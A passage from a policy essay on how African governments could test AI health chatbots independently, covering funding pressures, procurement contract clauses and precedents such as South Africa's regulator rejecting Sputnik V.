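The host country could also put pressure on the institute. Smart Africa, the alliance behind the Africa AI Council, began in Kigali, and Rwanda has an agreement with Anthropic that provides AI models and API credits. There is no evidence that the agreement has influenced anyone, but an institute in Kigali that planned to criticise an Anthropic model would need protection from a government that valued the partnership. The same problem would arise in Nairobi, since Kenya has signed a declaration of cooperation with Anthropic.

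Donors create a similar risk. Ugwumba (2026) argues that African governments have organised their AI rules around "development", which lets the companies they are supposed to govern help write those rules. The argument concerns national strategies, and helping to write one isn't the same as controlling a test. Still, technology companies helped to fund Nigeria's strategy, and a testing institute that depended on free credits from the same companies would be more exposed to their influence. Donors could reduce the risk by providing several years' funding in advance, with no right to approve publications.

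A group of countries that share a language seems a better starting point than an institute for all 54 African states. Four governments can agree on a test more easily than fifty, and the group could begin with money from its members' health ministries while each country kept its own legal powers. Medicines regulators in southern Africa already assess products together in much the same way. A continental body could later maintain a shared library of test questions and help countries that have no testers.

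### Using contracts

A government that buys an AI system doesn't have to wait for an AI law. Kenya's public procurement act of 2015 already requires public bodies to have a committee inspect what a supplier delivers, check that it meets the contract and, where necessary, test goods. The health ministry would have to write the contract so that these checks meant something for a chatbot. As well as the fixed version and the notice of changes discussed earlier, it could require:

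- an account for an outside team of the ministry's choice, with enough queries to run and repeat the test
- written permission for red-teaming from both the supplier and the developer of the underlying model
- the right to publish the results under the product's name, after giving the supplier two weeks to point out errors
- a pass mark, set in advance, on questions that the supplier hasn't seen
- the right to end the contract without a penalty if the system fails.

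A Nairobi company that builds a chatbot on an American model can give testers access to its own service, but it can't stop the model's developer from suspending the account.

The ministry could enforce these terms by withholding payment. If it paid $200,000 a year for the chatbot and held back 20% until the chatbot passed its tests, the supplier would risk losing $40,000. That is slightly more than the highest fine in Kenya's stalled bill, and the ministry wouldn't need to win a court case to keep the money.

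African governments rarely publish their AI contracts, so it is hard to tell whether any already contain such terms. An older Kenyan case shows why access matters. After the August 2017 presidential election, the Supreme Court ordered the electoral commission to let the losing side and court experts examine its servers, part of a system bought from a French company. The commission gave only partial access. The court held this against the commission and annulled the election. The commission may have been unwilling rather than unable to comply, which no contract can fix. But if a public body has agreed with its supplier in advance who may see the records, and how quickly, it can't blame the supplier for a delay.

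Contracts don't protect a parent who asks a free chatbot on her own phone. They may also be weaker when a donor or developer supplies the system for free, because the ministry has no payment to withhold. But the ministry still controls access to public clinics, which these organisations want, and it can make testing a condition of entry. Kenya's procurement law exempts some purchases under agreements with foreign governments and agencies, so officials would have to put the testing terms in those agreements.

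A small country may fear that a supplier will refuse to sell to it. If several ministries used the same clauses, each would take less risk, and suppliers would have to negotiate only once. This would require a shared document rather than a new institution, and the Africa AI Council could publish that document within months.

### How to recognise an independent tester

Better evidence that a body can test independently would be an unfavourable result that it published under the product's name and was able to defend when the supplier disputed it. A founding law, a budget and a building don't prove that the body can do this.

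In October 2021 South Africa's medicines regulator, SAHPRA, declined to approve Sputnik V, a Russian COVID-19 vaccine, because earlier research suggested that vaccines using the same type of virus might make men more likely to catch HIV. South Africa has one of the world's largest HIV epidemics, so the possible danger mattered more there than in most countries that had approved the vaccine. The Russian developer called the concern unfounded, but SAHPRA kept to its decision, even though Russia and South Africa are partners in BRICS. Neighbouring Namibia suspended its own use of the vaccine. SAHPRA had the legal power to refuse approval, the expertise to apply foreign research to local conditions without running a new trial, and the freedom to announce its conclusion.

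A supplier may dispute a result because the test was bad, so outsiders need enough detail to repeat the test. Suppose a Kenyan team reported that the ministry's chatbot referred children with danger signs to a clinic in only 80 of 100 test cases, and the company said the cases were unrealistic. A second team could write 100 new cases with different clinicians. The first result would look sound if the chatbot made the referral in 78 of those, but if it did so in 97, the first team's cases or grading would need rechecking.

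After publishing a disputed result, a team is independent if it can test the next version without asking the company for a favour, and its work has some effect if the ministry delays the launch until the fault is fixed. If the team loses its account or its grant within a few months, it probably depended on someone else's goodwill. None of the four bodies appears to have published a disputed result of this kind. Kenya's team may be the nearest to doing so, because it could rerun the Kiswahili part of the February 2025 joint test on the two open-weight models and publish the scores under the models' real names.
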